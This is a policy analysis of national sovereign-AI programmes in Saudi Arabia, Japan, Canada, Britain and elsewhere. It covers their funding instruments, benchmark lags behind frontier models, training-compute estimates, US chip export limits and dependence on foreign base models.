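In 2025 work on ALLaM passed to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. That August, Humain launched an Arabic chat application with a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model. A state-owned company can raise money, hire at commercial salaries and sell services more easily than a data authority can. But it also needs revenue, which gives it a reason not to release the weights of its best models.

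### Japan moves from many developers to one

Since February 2024, Japan's economy ministry has run GENIAC, a programme that selects developers in rounds and pays much of their computing bill. The Tokyo company Preferred Networks used the first round to train PLaMo-100B from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics, a public body, led the training of a 172-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens and published the weights. Training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the total for A.X K1, which was trained on five times as much text.

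These awards, like the early rounds of South Korea's competition, spread the money too thinly to pay for a very large model. At the end of 2025, Japan was planning to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years to support a new company that would build a model of about a trillion parameters. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were expected to take part. The budget for the first year, starting in April 2026, set aside 387.3 billion yen for domestic models, data and AI for robots.

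Japan's plan averages about $1.3 billion a year, two and a half times the training budget in the earlier example of how a fixed sum falls behind. If frontier costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the extra money delays the same decline by about nine months. Japan has a better chance of producing a good model for factories and robots, because its manufacturers hold data that American developers lack.

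The plan also helps explain why Japan ranks next to the Emirates at the top of CNAS's list of disclosed investment. The list counts both early announcements and money already spent, because its source documents seldom separate the two.

### Canada buys shares in Cohere

On October 29, 2026, Canada announced it would invest up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, calls it probably the largest federal share purchase in a single private technology company. The investment is three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which has a similar purpose.

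Cohere already depended partly on public money. In December 2024 the Canadian government had promised it up to C$240 million towards computing. Cohere develops its own models, including Command A, a 2025 model with 111 billion parameters. It published Command A's weights for research but not for commercial use.

The state's money is part of a funding round in which Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the company was valued at US$20.5 billion before the round, which roughly matches Cohere's figure once the full US$5 billion is added. On these figures, Canada would supply up to 23 percent of the round and own about 4.5 percent of the company.

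A shareholder with 4.5 percent of the votes cannot decide much, so the contract matters more than the shares. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere has agreed to:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
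- stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

This list includes no board seat or veto for the government, no performance target for the models, and no promise to publish weights or to keep serving public offices in a crisis. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. Staged payment gives Ottawa leverage until the last instalment if it can withhold money when Cohere breaks a promise. Scott reports that venture capitalists were still asking, days after the announcement, what milestones the company had to reach and what control the state would get.

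The computing pledge of C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) would pay for a data centre of some 32 megawatts at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, whereas Leicht thinks a serious attempt at the frontier needs 5 to 6 gigawatts. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere's wider plans include $4 billion for research and infrastructure by the end of 2031.

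Buying shares alongside private investors has a clear advantage over giving a grant because those investors are also risking money on the company. Cohere says that its recurring revenue grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September and that it has 300 customers, including the Royal Bank of Canada and Fujitsu. Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of Cohere's quality, because Nvidia stands to get some of its money back when Cohere buys chips.

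It is less clear how Canadian Cohere will remain. Germany's Schwarz Group, a retailer, leads the funding round with $600 million, about half of what Canada may put in. In September, Cohere agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The promise to stay incorporated in Canada offers some protection because it keeps the company under Canadian law. A German ministry using Cohere's models would then depend on a foreign government, much as it does now when it uses American models, though it may trust Canada's government more.

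Critics also object to the government choosing which company to back. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has said that Cohere will not be the last company the government invests in. Investing in several companies would reduce the risk of backing the wrong developer. So far, however, Cohere alone has received nearly as much as the government recently promised to the entire Canadian venture capital industry.

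### Britain tries several methods at once

Britain's plans are spread over so many announcements that the sums are difficult to add up, and some of the figures probably overlap. The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*. In October 2026, HM Treasury added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in companies directly, according to its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the cost of the government's sovereignty plan at £1.1 billion.

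The UK government promises up to £2 billion for computing in its *UK Compute Roadmap*. Over £1 billion of this will expand the national network of AI research computers twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million will pay for a new supercomputer service in Edinburgh.

The October package also gives another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' models. This is twice the amount added to the Sovereign AI Fund. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although ministers warned in the same announcement against relying entirely on foreign technology.

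A private company leads Britain's best-known attempt at a large domestic model. In June 2026 the London startup Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls the country's first sovereign frontier model and will train on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, lists 11 organisations that signed memoranda to help shape the model, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems. Such memoranda seldom oblige anyone to buy, but they give Cosine demanding users who can say early on what they need, which most public projects lack.

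Isambard-AI is small for training a "frontier" model. It has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, half as many as the Swiss computer that trained Apertus. If Cosine had every chip for a year and matched the Swiss team's speed per chip, it could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold for a frontier model. One project is more likely to get a quarter of the machine for three months, which would give about 3 × 10^24 operations, half the training compute of Apertus. Cosine could still produce a good coding or banking model with that much compute, especially if it started from open weights.

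In November 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, set out a roadmap for a more modest project, a medium-sized open model. If the model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the final training run would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or 12 days on the whole of the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Computing time is therefore a small obstacle. It will be harder to keep a team together for the second and third versions, and to show that the model does something that free models of the same size do not.

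The roadmap also reflects a change of mind in British policy circles. A government taskforce had rejected a "BritGPT" as a waste of public money. That objection largely does not apply to a medium-sized model, because such a model costs far less and is not meant to rival ChatGPT.

### Shares, subsidies and institutes compared

| Instrument | Examples | Who controls release | Who bears the loss | What the public gets |
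|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shares | Cohere | The company | The state and the other shareholders | A share of any profit, plus whatever the company promised |
| State-owned company | Humain | The state, as owner | Mostly the state | Profits and services |
| Subsidised or free chips | Sarvam, PLaMo-100B, Lumen Sovereign | The developer, within the terms of the award | The state loses the subsidy, the developer the rest | What the terms require |
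| Public institute | Falcon, K2, the Turing Institute's planned model | The institute or its ministry | The state | Usually open weights, research and trained people |

If a government spends $100 million to cover 40 percent of developers' chip bills for a model, it supports $250 million of computing. The developers risk the other $150 million, so they will be careful with it, but they will also build what they can sell. If the government instead gives the $100 million to an institute, it gets only $100 million of work and loses all of it if the model is poor. However, it can order a model for a language with no paying customers and publish the weights as soon as the model is finished.

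A government that buys shares may get its money back. If it pays $100 million for 4.5 percent of a company that later triples in value, its stake is worth $300 million, less any dilution from new shares. This return doesn't depend on the public using the model. It can even conflict with public use, because releasing the weights for free may reduce the company's sales and so the value of the state's shares. A finance ministry that owns shares in a developer therefore has a reason to prefer closed models, even if the AI minister advocates open ones.

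Conditions are easiest to attach to chip subsidies, because the developer wants the chips at the start and the state can refuse to lend them. South Korea required the teams in its competition to publish their weights. The EU's first competition for computing time let winners publish research findings instead. Without such requirements, a subsidy does little for a country beyond strengthening the company that receives it.

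The state controls everything about an institute except its staff, who can leave. Abu Dhabi can pay enough to keep good researchers, but a British or Japanese institute on public pay scales will probably lose some to private developers, as the Apertus team may. The country loses less if they join a domestic company like Sarvam or Cohere, but it loses their work entirely if they move to California.

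Governments can combine these methods. South Korea lent chips in its earlier competition and now intends to buy shares in its frontier project. Canada could ask Cohere, in return for a later instalment of funding, to deposit a copy of its model weights that public offices may run if the company fails or changes hands. This would demand little of Cohere while the company is doing well, and it would let Canadians keep using the model after a bankruptcy, which neither a 4.5 percent stake nor a headquarters in Toronto guarantees.

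## How far national models trail the best ones

On current tests, no national model comes close to the best American and Chinese ones. K2 Horizon, from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has the highest up-to-date score among them, with 18 points on the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, an American model from September, scored 50, and newer models have since overtaken it. South Korea's Motif 3 came closer in August, when it scored 47 on an easier version of the index and the best public model scored 63.

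### Scores in August and November 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced most of the index's component tests that autumn, so the scores below can be compared within a column but not between columns. Each percentage shows a score as a share of the first score in its column.

| Model | Country | August 2026 (version 4.1.1) | November 2026 (version 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 | – |
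| Claude Fable 5.1 | United States | – | 50 |
| Kimi K3 (best open-weight model in August) | China | 57 (90%) | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model in November) | China | – | 46 (92%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | China | 52 (83%) | 20 (40%) |
| Mistral Large 4 (private) | France | – | 26 (52%) |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 (75%) | – |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 37 (59%) | – |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 35 (56%) | 9 (18%) |
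| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 31 (49%) | – |
| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates | – | 18 (36%) |
| K2-V2 | United Arab Emirates | 14 (22%) | – |

The Korean scores for August come from Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Kimi K3's score of 57 is from July, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the small update in early August changed most scores by less than a point. Most of the November scores come from Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, and the score for Fable 5.1 comes from its *Claude Fable 5.1*.

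The November percentages are too high because Fable 5.1 was no longer the best public model. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. LLMBase, a third-party site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 59.4 but doesn't give the index version. If that is a version 5.0 score, K2 Horizon had 30 percent of the top score, A.X K2 had 15 percent and even Kimi K3.1 Pro had only 77 percent.

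A.X K2 did badly even among open-weight models. The median score for those of similar size was 23, according to Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*. K2 Horizon also scored below that median, but it tied with Beam 1.0, a larger model from the American company Reflection, and beat one of Nvidia's models. Some well-funded American developers of open models are therefore about as far behind the best models as Abu Dhabi is.

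The comparison of open-weight models includes no Swiss, Indian, Japanese or Latin American models. Missing scores are common. Raschka (2026) found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of 110 models at the start of November. But the results in earlier sections give no reason to expect high scores from Apertus or Latam-GPT, which both did worse than 2024 models from Meta on most general tests.

### Motif 3 and the 95 percent target

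The top score in August was 63, so a Korean model needed 60 points to meet the competition's target of 95 percent of the top score. Motif 3 was 13 points short, at 75 percent. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the new Fable 5.1 a score of 66, which lowered Motif 3 to 71 percent of the top score. Solar Open 2, the best of the three models that stayed in the competition, was at 59 percent in August.

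Korea's science ministry said the gap to the world's top models had narrowed since the first round (Lee, 2026). In January the best Korean model, LG's K-EXAONE, scored 32 points (The Korea Times, 2026), which was 63 percent of the 51 points scored by the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Motif 3 raised Korea's best score to 75 percent of the leader's. Without Motif 3, the figure would have been slightly lower than in January, although the two rounds used different versions of the index.

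Motif 3's tenth place in the world probably came from a ranking of developers. At least eleven individual models had higher scores by mid-August, several from the same few companies. Opper, a company that sells access to many models, ranks it 108th of 524 on its page *Motif 3*.

Motif 3's current standing is uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta)* lists no score for the trial release on the current version of the index, and Solar Open 2 has none either. Two models scored on both versions allow a rough estimate. A.X K2 fell from 35 to 9 and Qwen3.8 27B from 52 to 20, and a straight line between them puts Motif 3 at about 17. That is nearly level with K2 Horizon and well below Mistral Large 4, which is now probably the best model from outside the United States and China.

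A model with 95 percent of the top score can still do much worse on a particular task. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), or 95 percent of the 60 scored by Claude Fable 5, the leading public model. In British and American government tests that month, Kimi K3 broke all the way into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so six or seven times in ten, Woodward and Rogoyski report.

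### The lag in months

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51 in June 2026. The first closed model to reach that level, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had done so 3.4 months earlier, in early March.

The same method gives Motif 3 a lag of at least five months, because it came out on August 12 and GPT-5.4 had already passed 47 points in March. An earlier model may also have passed 47, and the best candidate is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which scored 51 on the easier version in use that winter. K-EXAONE's score dropped from 32 on that version to 22 on the August one, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*. The same drop in points would put GPT-5.2 at 41 on the August version, and the same percentage drop would put it at 35. Both estimates are below 47, so Motif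 3's lag was probably between five and eight months.

By the same estimate, Solar Open 2 and A.X K2 were about level with GPT-5.2, and K-EXAONE 2.0 was clearly behind it. This puts the three models roughly eight months or more behind the best models.

| Model | Release | Compared with | Test | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
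| Motif 3 | August 2026 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 5 to 8 months |
| Solar Open 2, A.X K2, K-EXAONE 2.0 | August 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Intelligence Index | About 8 months or more |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | At least 13 months |
| Latam-GPT | May 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-ProX | At least 22 months |

The lags for Apertus and Latam-GPT are minimums, because both models scored below Llama 3.1 and closed models had reached Llama's level before Llama did. By the straight-line estimate used for Motif 3, K2 Horizon's 18 points correspond to about 49 on the August version. GPT-5.4 had passed that level in March, so K2 Horizon was at least eight months behind by late November.

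A model's lag also grows by a month every month until its developer releases a better one. Motif 3 was at least five months behind the best models when it came out and is at least nine months behind in December. For comparison, Epoch AI calculates from its own index that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

### Why the share and the lag can disagree

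Replacing the tests can greatly change a model's share while barely changing its lag. Opper gives Motif 3 a score of 33.6 on an intermediate version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on what appears to be the same version. Motif 3 therefore scores 63 percent as high as Fable 5.1, compared with 71 percent on the August tests, though neither model had changed. The lag changes only if the new tests alter which older models rank above Motif 3.

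The share also depends on where the scale starts. One of the index's nine tests sets office tasks, such as preparing documents from a large folder of files, and rates models by Elo, a system from chess in which only differences between ratings matter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the formula that turns the rating into part of the index:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

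A model rated 1,000 gets 0.25 and one rated 1,500 gets 0.5, so the weaker model has half the stronger one's score. Without the subtraction in the formula, it would have two-thirds. The ratings would still be 500 points apart, so judges would be just as likely to prefer the stronger model's work. A 95 percent target therefore means little unless the government also specifies the tests and the scale.

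A lag of a few months also matters more when the best models are improving quickly. Between March and July 2026, the top score rose from 51, set by GPT-5.4, to 63.

### How much computation the models used

The usual formula for training compute gives the following estimates.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
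| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| National Institute of Informatics model (Japan) | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Latam-GPT (further training only) | 70 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The Swiss team's figure for Apertus is 6.74 × 10^24, 7 percent above the estimate. Much of the difference is probably because the formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones.

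The chips that trained A.X K1 ran at only 10 to 16 percent of their peak speed. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained in an 8-bit number format, which roughly doubles an H200's peak to nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second. Each chip sustained 200 to 310 trillion. Better software might have allowed SK Telecom a larger training run on the same machines.

Frontier developers seldom publish their training compute, but it can be roughly estimated from cost. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million in 2025. At $3 per chip-hour and 300 trillion operations per second per chip, that would buy about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 27 times the estimate for Apertus and 87 times the one for A.X K1. The real figure is probably higher, since a company that owns its chips likely pays less than $3 an hour for them. If frontier training compute has since grown fivefold, in line with the recent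 trend, the largest runs of mid-2026 used almost 10^27 FLOP, over 400 times as much as A.X K1.

Motif 3 shows how weakly compute predicts quality. It has 13 billion active parameters, so if Motif trained it on as many tokens as Apertus, the run took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used for Apertus. Yet it scored within four points of a model that OpenAI had released five months earlier, while Apertus was behind Meta's models from the year before. Motif started later, so it could copy better methods, and it built its model for coding and agent tasks, which the Swiss team had done little work on.

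### Old abilities get cheaper

On December 2, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 11 for MiniCPM5, a small model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. A.X K2, which SK Telecom had released less than four months earlier, scored two points lower. MiniCPM5 has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active, while A.X K2 has 692 billion, of which 33 billion are active. MiniCPM5 therefore needs about a thirteenth of the computation for each token, and a ministry could run it on a single chip.

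Prices fall just as fast. In July 2026, the lowest price for performance at about GLM-5.2's level fell from $0.32 to $0.21 per test task in roughly a week, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, cost $2.75 per task.

Published methods explain part of this. Once a developer has shown that a design works, others can use it without paying for the experiments that failed. A.X K1, for example, uses multi-head latent attention, a design that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. It saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier tokens. But frontier developers keep their newest methods secret, and other developers learn about them only when somebody publishes them.

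Distillation also helps. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which costs much less than hiring experts to write them. CNAS lists model-generated text among A.X K1's training data but does not name the models that produced it. Developers can only distill models they have access to, so if a company withholds its best model or forbids using it to train rivals, followers have to learn from an older one.

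Better chips also help. Motif had Nvidia's B200s, a generation newer than the H200s that SK Telecom used for A.X K1. But chips help a country catch up less than published methods do, because frontier developers buy the same chips in far greater numbers. Those developers spend the savings from better chips on larger training runs, and their budgets are growing too.

A country's models can improve quickly without closing the gap. On the August version of the index, LG went from 22 points with K-EXAONE in January to 31 with K-EXAONE 2.0 seven months later. The top score rose by 12 points in less time, from March to July. K-EXAONE had been 29 points behind GPT-5.4, and K-EXAONE 2.0 was 32 points behind Claude Opus 5, although LG's score had risen from 43 to 49 percent of the top score.

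Upstage gained on the leaders. Its commercial model Solar Pro 4 scored 42 in August, up from 14 for the version released in April (Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026)). It improved most at working with long texts and at agentic tasks. On a test of factual knowledge, Solar Pro 4 answered 19 percent of questions correctly, the same as before, and made fewer mistakes only because it declined to answer most of the questions. Developers can apparently teach a model to work in many steps much faster than they can expand its knowledge, so the first large jump may be easier than the next.

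### What could make these figures misleading

Motif 3's share fell when Artificial Analysis replaced some of its tests. The fall is consistent with Motif having tuned the model to the old tests, as some people suspected, but an untuned model could also have lost ground. The new tests contain more long tasks that weaker models fail completely, which is why A.X K2 lost three-quarters of its points between August and November while Fable 5.1 lost a quarter. Artificial Analysis also made tuning harder in an autumn update, which raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40 to 45 percent, according to The Code's repost of the firm's announcement.

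Motif 3 scored 83 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but completed only 5 percent of a set of tasks based on long professional documents. Those tasks give no credit for partly correct answers, so the 5 percent exaggerates its weakness. Still, a government that wanted help with case files would find Motif 3 much further behind the best models than one that wanted a science tutor.

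The index is also mainly in English. Artificial Analysis tests 16 languages separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each, and leaves the results out of the index. This probably makes national models look somewhat worse than they are for local users, but Korean-language results do not show a large advantage that the index misses. The government agency's tests in South Korea's second round were too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones, since all four teams had similarly high scores.

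The gap is larger when unreleased models are counted. Outside testers could not score the restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The score for the public version, Fable 5, was probably too low as well. On about 8 percent of the index's tasks, mostly science questions, its safeguards passed the work to an older model, and Artificial Analysis counted that model's answers. The public score is the right comparison for a ministry choosing a model to buy, but a defence ministry also has to consider what an opponent with the restricted models could do.

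### Which models count as near-frontier

No national model is near-frontier when measured by share of the top score. Motif 3 came closest, with 75 percent of the top score in August. A threshold low enough to include it would also have included Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on one good chip. K2 Horizon had at most 36 percent in November, and Mistral Large 4, which is not a national model, had at most 52 percent.

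If near-frontier means no more than six months behind the best models, Motif 3 qualified at its release only if its lag was at the low end of the five-to-eight-month range, and it no longer qualifies. It was also at least two months behind the best open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June. The other Korean models and K2 Horizon are more than six months behind, and Apertus and Latam-GPT are much further behind than that.

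South Korea's three remaining teams have until February 2027 to improve. To reach even 95 percent of Fable 5.1's score on the current version of the index, a team's model would need 48 points, two more than the world's best open-weight model had in November. SK Telecom's A.X K2, the only one of the three teams' models with a score on that version, has 9 points.

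## Who supplies the money, chips and base models

A government's own model can still depend on other countries for almost everything needed to build and run it. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those have an American partner, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects.

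The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026. Some of that rise may reflect less complete documentation, since a project can look more independent than it is when its developers don't name their suppliers.

### A few governments provide most of the money

The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed. Ten countries account for about 90 percent, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Most other countries have disclosed no more than a few hundred million dollars.

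The CNAS totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so a dollar in a five-year plan like Japan's can count as much as a dollar spent on a running data centre. They also omit undisclosed budgets, such as the one for Poland's Helios supercomputer. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain, but the concentration of funding is probably real, because the gap between the Emirates and a country like Chile is too wide for accounting differences to explain.

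A government that pays for its own project can at least decide what to build, but some countries rely on foreign money and lack that control. The University of Cape Town is setting up shared computing for African researchers with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million), and the project's public funders are British and Canadian. The university will host the machines and aims to serve about 300 users by the third year, but any expansion may depend on foreign aid budgets.

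### Where a data centre stands and who can cut it off

A June 2025 analysis estimated that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of frontier computing power, based on where computing clusters are located. The American share would be larger if counted by chip supplier, because most of the rest of the world also uses American chips.

Nvidia supplies at least 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The share may be higher because some projects, including the one in Cape Town, haven't named their chips. Nvidia's main competitors in the index are AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which are also American.

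A data centre's location does not reliably indicate who controls it. The American company Oracle runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, even though the cloud is in the emirate, belongs to a government department and uses infrastructure from the local company G42.

| | Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud | Helios, Poland | Cape Town's shared computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The Abu Dhabi government | Poland and the EU | British and Canadian public funders |
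| Who runs it | Oracle | A Polish university computing centre | The University of Cape Town |
| Who supplies the AI chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Not disclosed |

If the US government ordered Oracle to stop serving Abu Dhabi, public offices there could lose access to Oracle's cloud within hours, much as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. A similar order affecting Poland would not shut down Helios, because Polish engineers run it. But Poland would lose access to new chips and probably to some spare parts and software updates, so the machine would become outdated over several years.

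A country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies still depends on American chips, but a cut-off would now take years to do its full damage, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier. CNAS understates this benefit when it says that such a country only moves its dependence to another layer.

The Emirates also have a much larger project that needs continuing American approval, since Washington could stop shipments of chips for it in any year. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States agreed to allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, one year's allowance would be more than six times the capacity that Abecassis and colleagues counted in all the G7 countries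 outside the United States.

Egan recommends that the United States keep the most advanced training at home and in its closest allies, and offer other partners "subfrontier" computing. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia would get large data centres, with safeguards to ensure that they did not overtake the United States.

### New American limits on chips

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would need a licence. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that chips sold there were unusually likely to be diverted. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence.

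The rule took effect three days later. It exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, although the seller must report those deals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can. The top-five supercomputer in Brazil's national AI plan would need American approval if it used these chips.

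The rule also covers who may use the chips after a sale. A data centre in a third country needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the aim is to stop such companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing abroad (BIS, 2026). A government that owns its data centre and chips may therefore still need a US licence to serve a Chinese company.

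Good relations with Washington may not prevent such limits. In July 2025, Egan had named Brazil as one of six countries the United States should draw closer through AI partnerships.

### Llama leads, but Chinese bases are spreading

Countries have more choice of base models than of chips. Meta's Llama is used in 14 of the 25 model projects with a named base, and Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second, according to CNAS. About three-fifths of the foreign bases are American. The developers of roughly 20 other projects neither name a base nor say they trained from scratch, so the real pattern could differ somewhat.

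Llama's lead comes from older projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* already counted 14 uses of Llama in data to January 2026, so the model apparently gained none in the following six months. Meta's plans may discourage new users. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's newer Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form.

Before 2025, only one national project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Alibaba's Qwen. Two projects in Thailand, one in the Emirates and one in Uganda adopted it in 2025, one each quarter. By mid-2026, national projects in six countries, including Egypt and Kazakhstan, had used Chinese base models. The university behind the Emirati project, K2 Think, has since replaced Qwen with a base model it trained itself. Three of the four projects that adopted Qwen in 2025 were in countries that work closely with the United States, so those ties did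 not stop them from choosing a Chinese model.

### Kazakhstan's AlemLLM

Kazakhstan presented AlemLLM in July 2025 as the largest Kazakh-language model. Officials said it outperformed ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh, according to El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025). Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology park, released the weights the following month. The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* called AlemLLM a domestic model.

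Both outlets also reported that AlemLLM was built on the "YuAI Lightning platform", probably a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. El.kz said the work took place during a visit by Kai-Fu Lee, who runs 01.AI. On the model's Hugging Face page, Astana Hub describes AlemLLM as "customized" and credits 01.AI with technical support. CNAS says the model reportedly has a proprietary Chinese base.

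Astana Hub published results for AlemLLM and several other models on six standard tests in three languages. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 82.6 | 84.8 | 92.1 |
| Yi-Lightning (China) | 81.2 | 83.4 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o (United States) | 77.6 | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| KazLLM 70B (Kazakhstan) | 76.6 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (United States) | 63.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 |

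AlemLLM beat Yi-Lightning by 1.4 points in Kazakh, the same margin as in Russian, but did worse on two of the six Kazakh tests. If Yi-Lightning was the base, nearly all of AlemLLM's ability in Kazakh came from China, and the customisation did little for Kazakh in particular.

KazLLM, an earlier Kazakh model built on Llama 3.1, shows a much larger local contribution. It scored 12.7 points above Meta's own assistant in Kazakh and almost as high in Russian. Latam-GPT gained only about two points over Llama on its regional test, perhaps because Llama was already good at Spanish and had more room to improve in Kazakh. Although AlemLLM is the better of the two Kazakh models, KazLLM is stronger evidence of what Kazakh researchers can do.

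Those researchers can also change suppliers. ISSAI built KazLLM on an American base model, but its newer *Qwen3.5 9B Base Kazakh* uses a Chinese one. The team kept its experience and could presumably reuse its Kazakh text.

Kazakhstan depends on the United States as well as China. Its state AI platform, run by NITEC, lists AlemLLM alongside a national supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips. Teachers across the country have licensed access to OpenAI's products (Alekeyev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*). Losing either partner would therefore be a setback but would not leave the country without AI.

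### What a supplier can take back

A developer cannot delete weights that a country has stored on its own machines, but it may be able to end the right to use them. AlemLLM has an Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permanent copyright permission. Meta's Llama licence ends if a user breaks its terms. A company that kept selling products based on the model after that could face a lawsuit, while a ministry running it for its own staff would probably be at less risk.

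If a developer stops releasing new models, the country keeps the old one but loses a cheap way to upgrade. A team that uses open weights can switch to another developer's model, as ISSAI did. But if AlemLLM's base is proprietary, Kazakhstan would need 01.AI's help to get the next version or would have to start again with another base.

Having a model's weights doesn't give a country the original training data or the ability to repeat the training. When the machines that run the model wear out, the country will probably have to buy American replacements, even if the model is Chinese.

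National projects could eventually use each other's models as bases. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that 43 of the 50 model projects in the January data had released their weights or said they would, and 26 of them had permissive licences. But there is little reason to build on these models yet, since even Alibaba's small Qwen3.8 27B outscored South Korea's Motif 3, the best national model, in August.

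### Washington sells packages

The United States wants foreign governments to buy its chips, models and software together. In April 2026, the Commerce Department invited companies to form consortia for the American AI Exports Program. Each consortium had to offer a complete package of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

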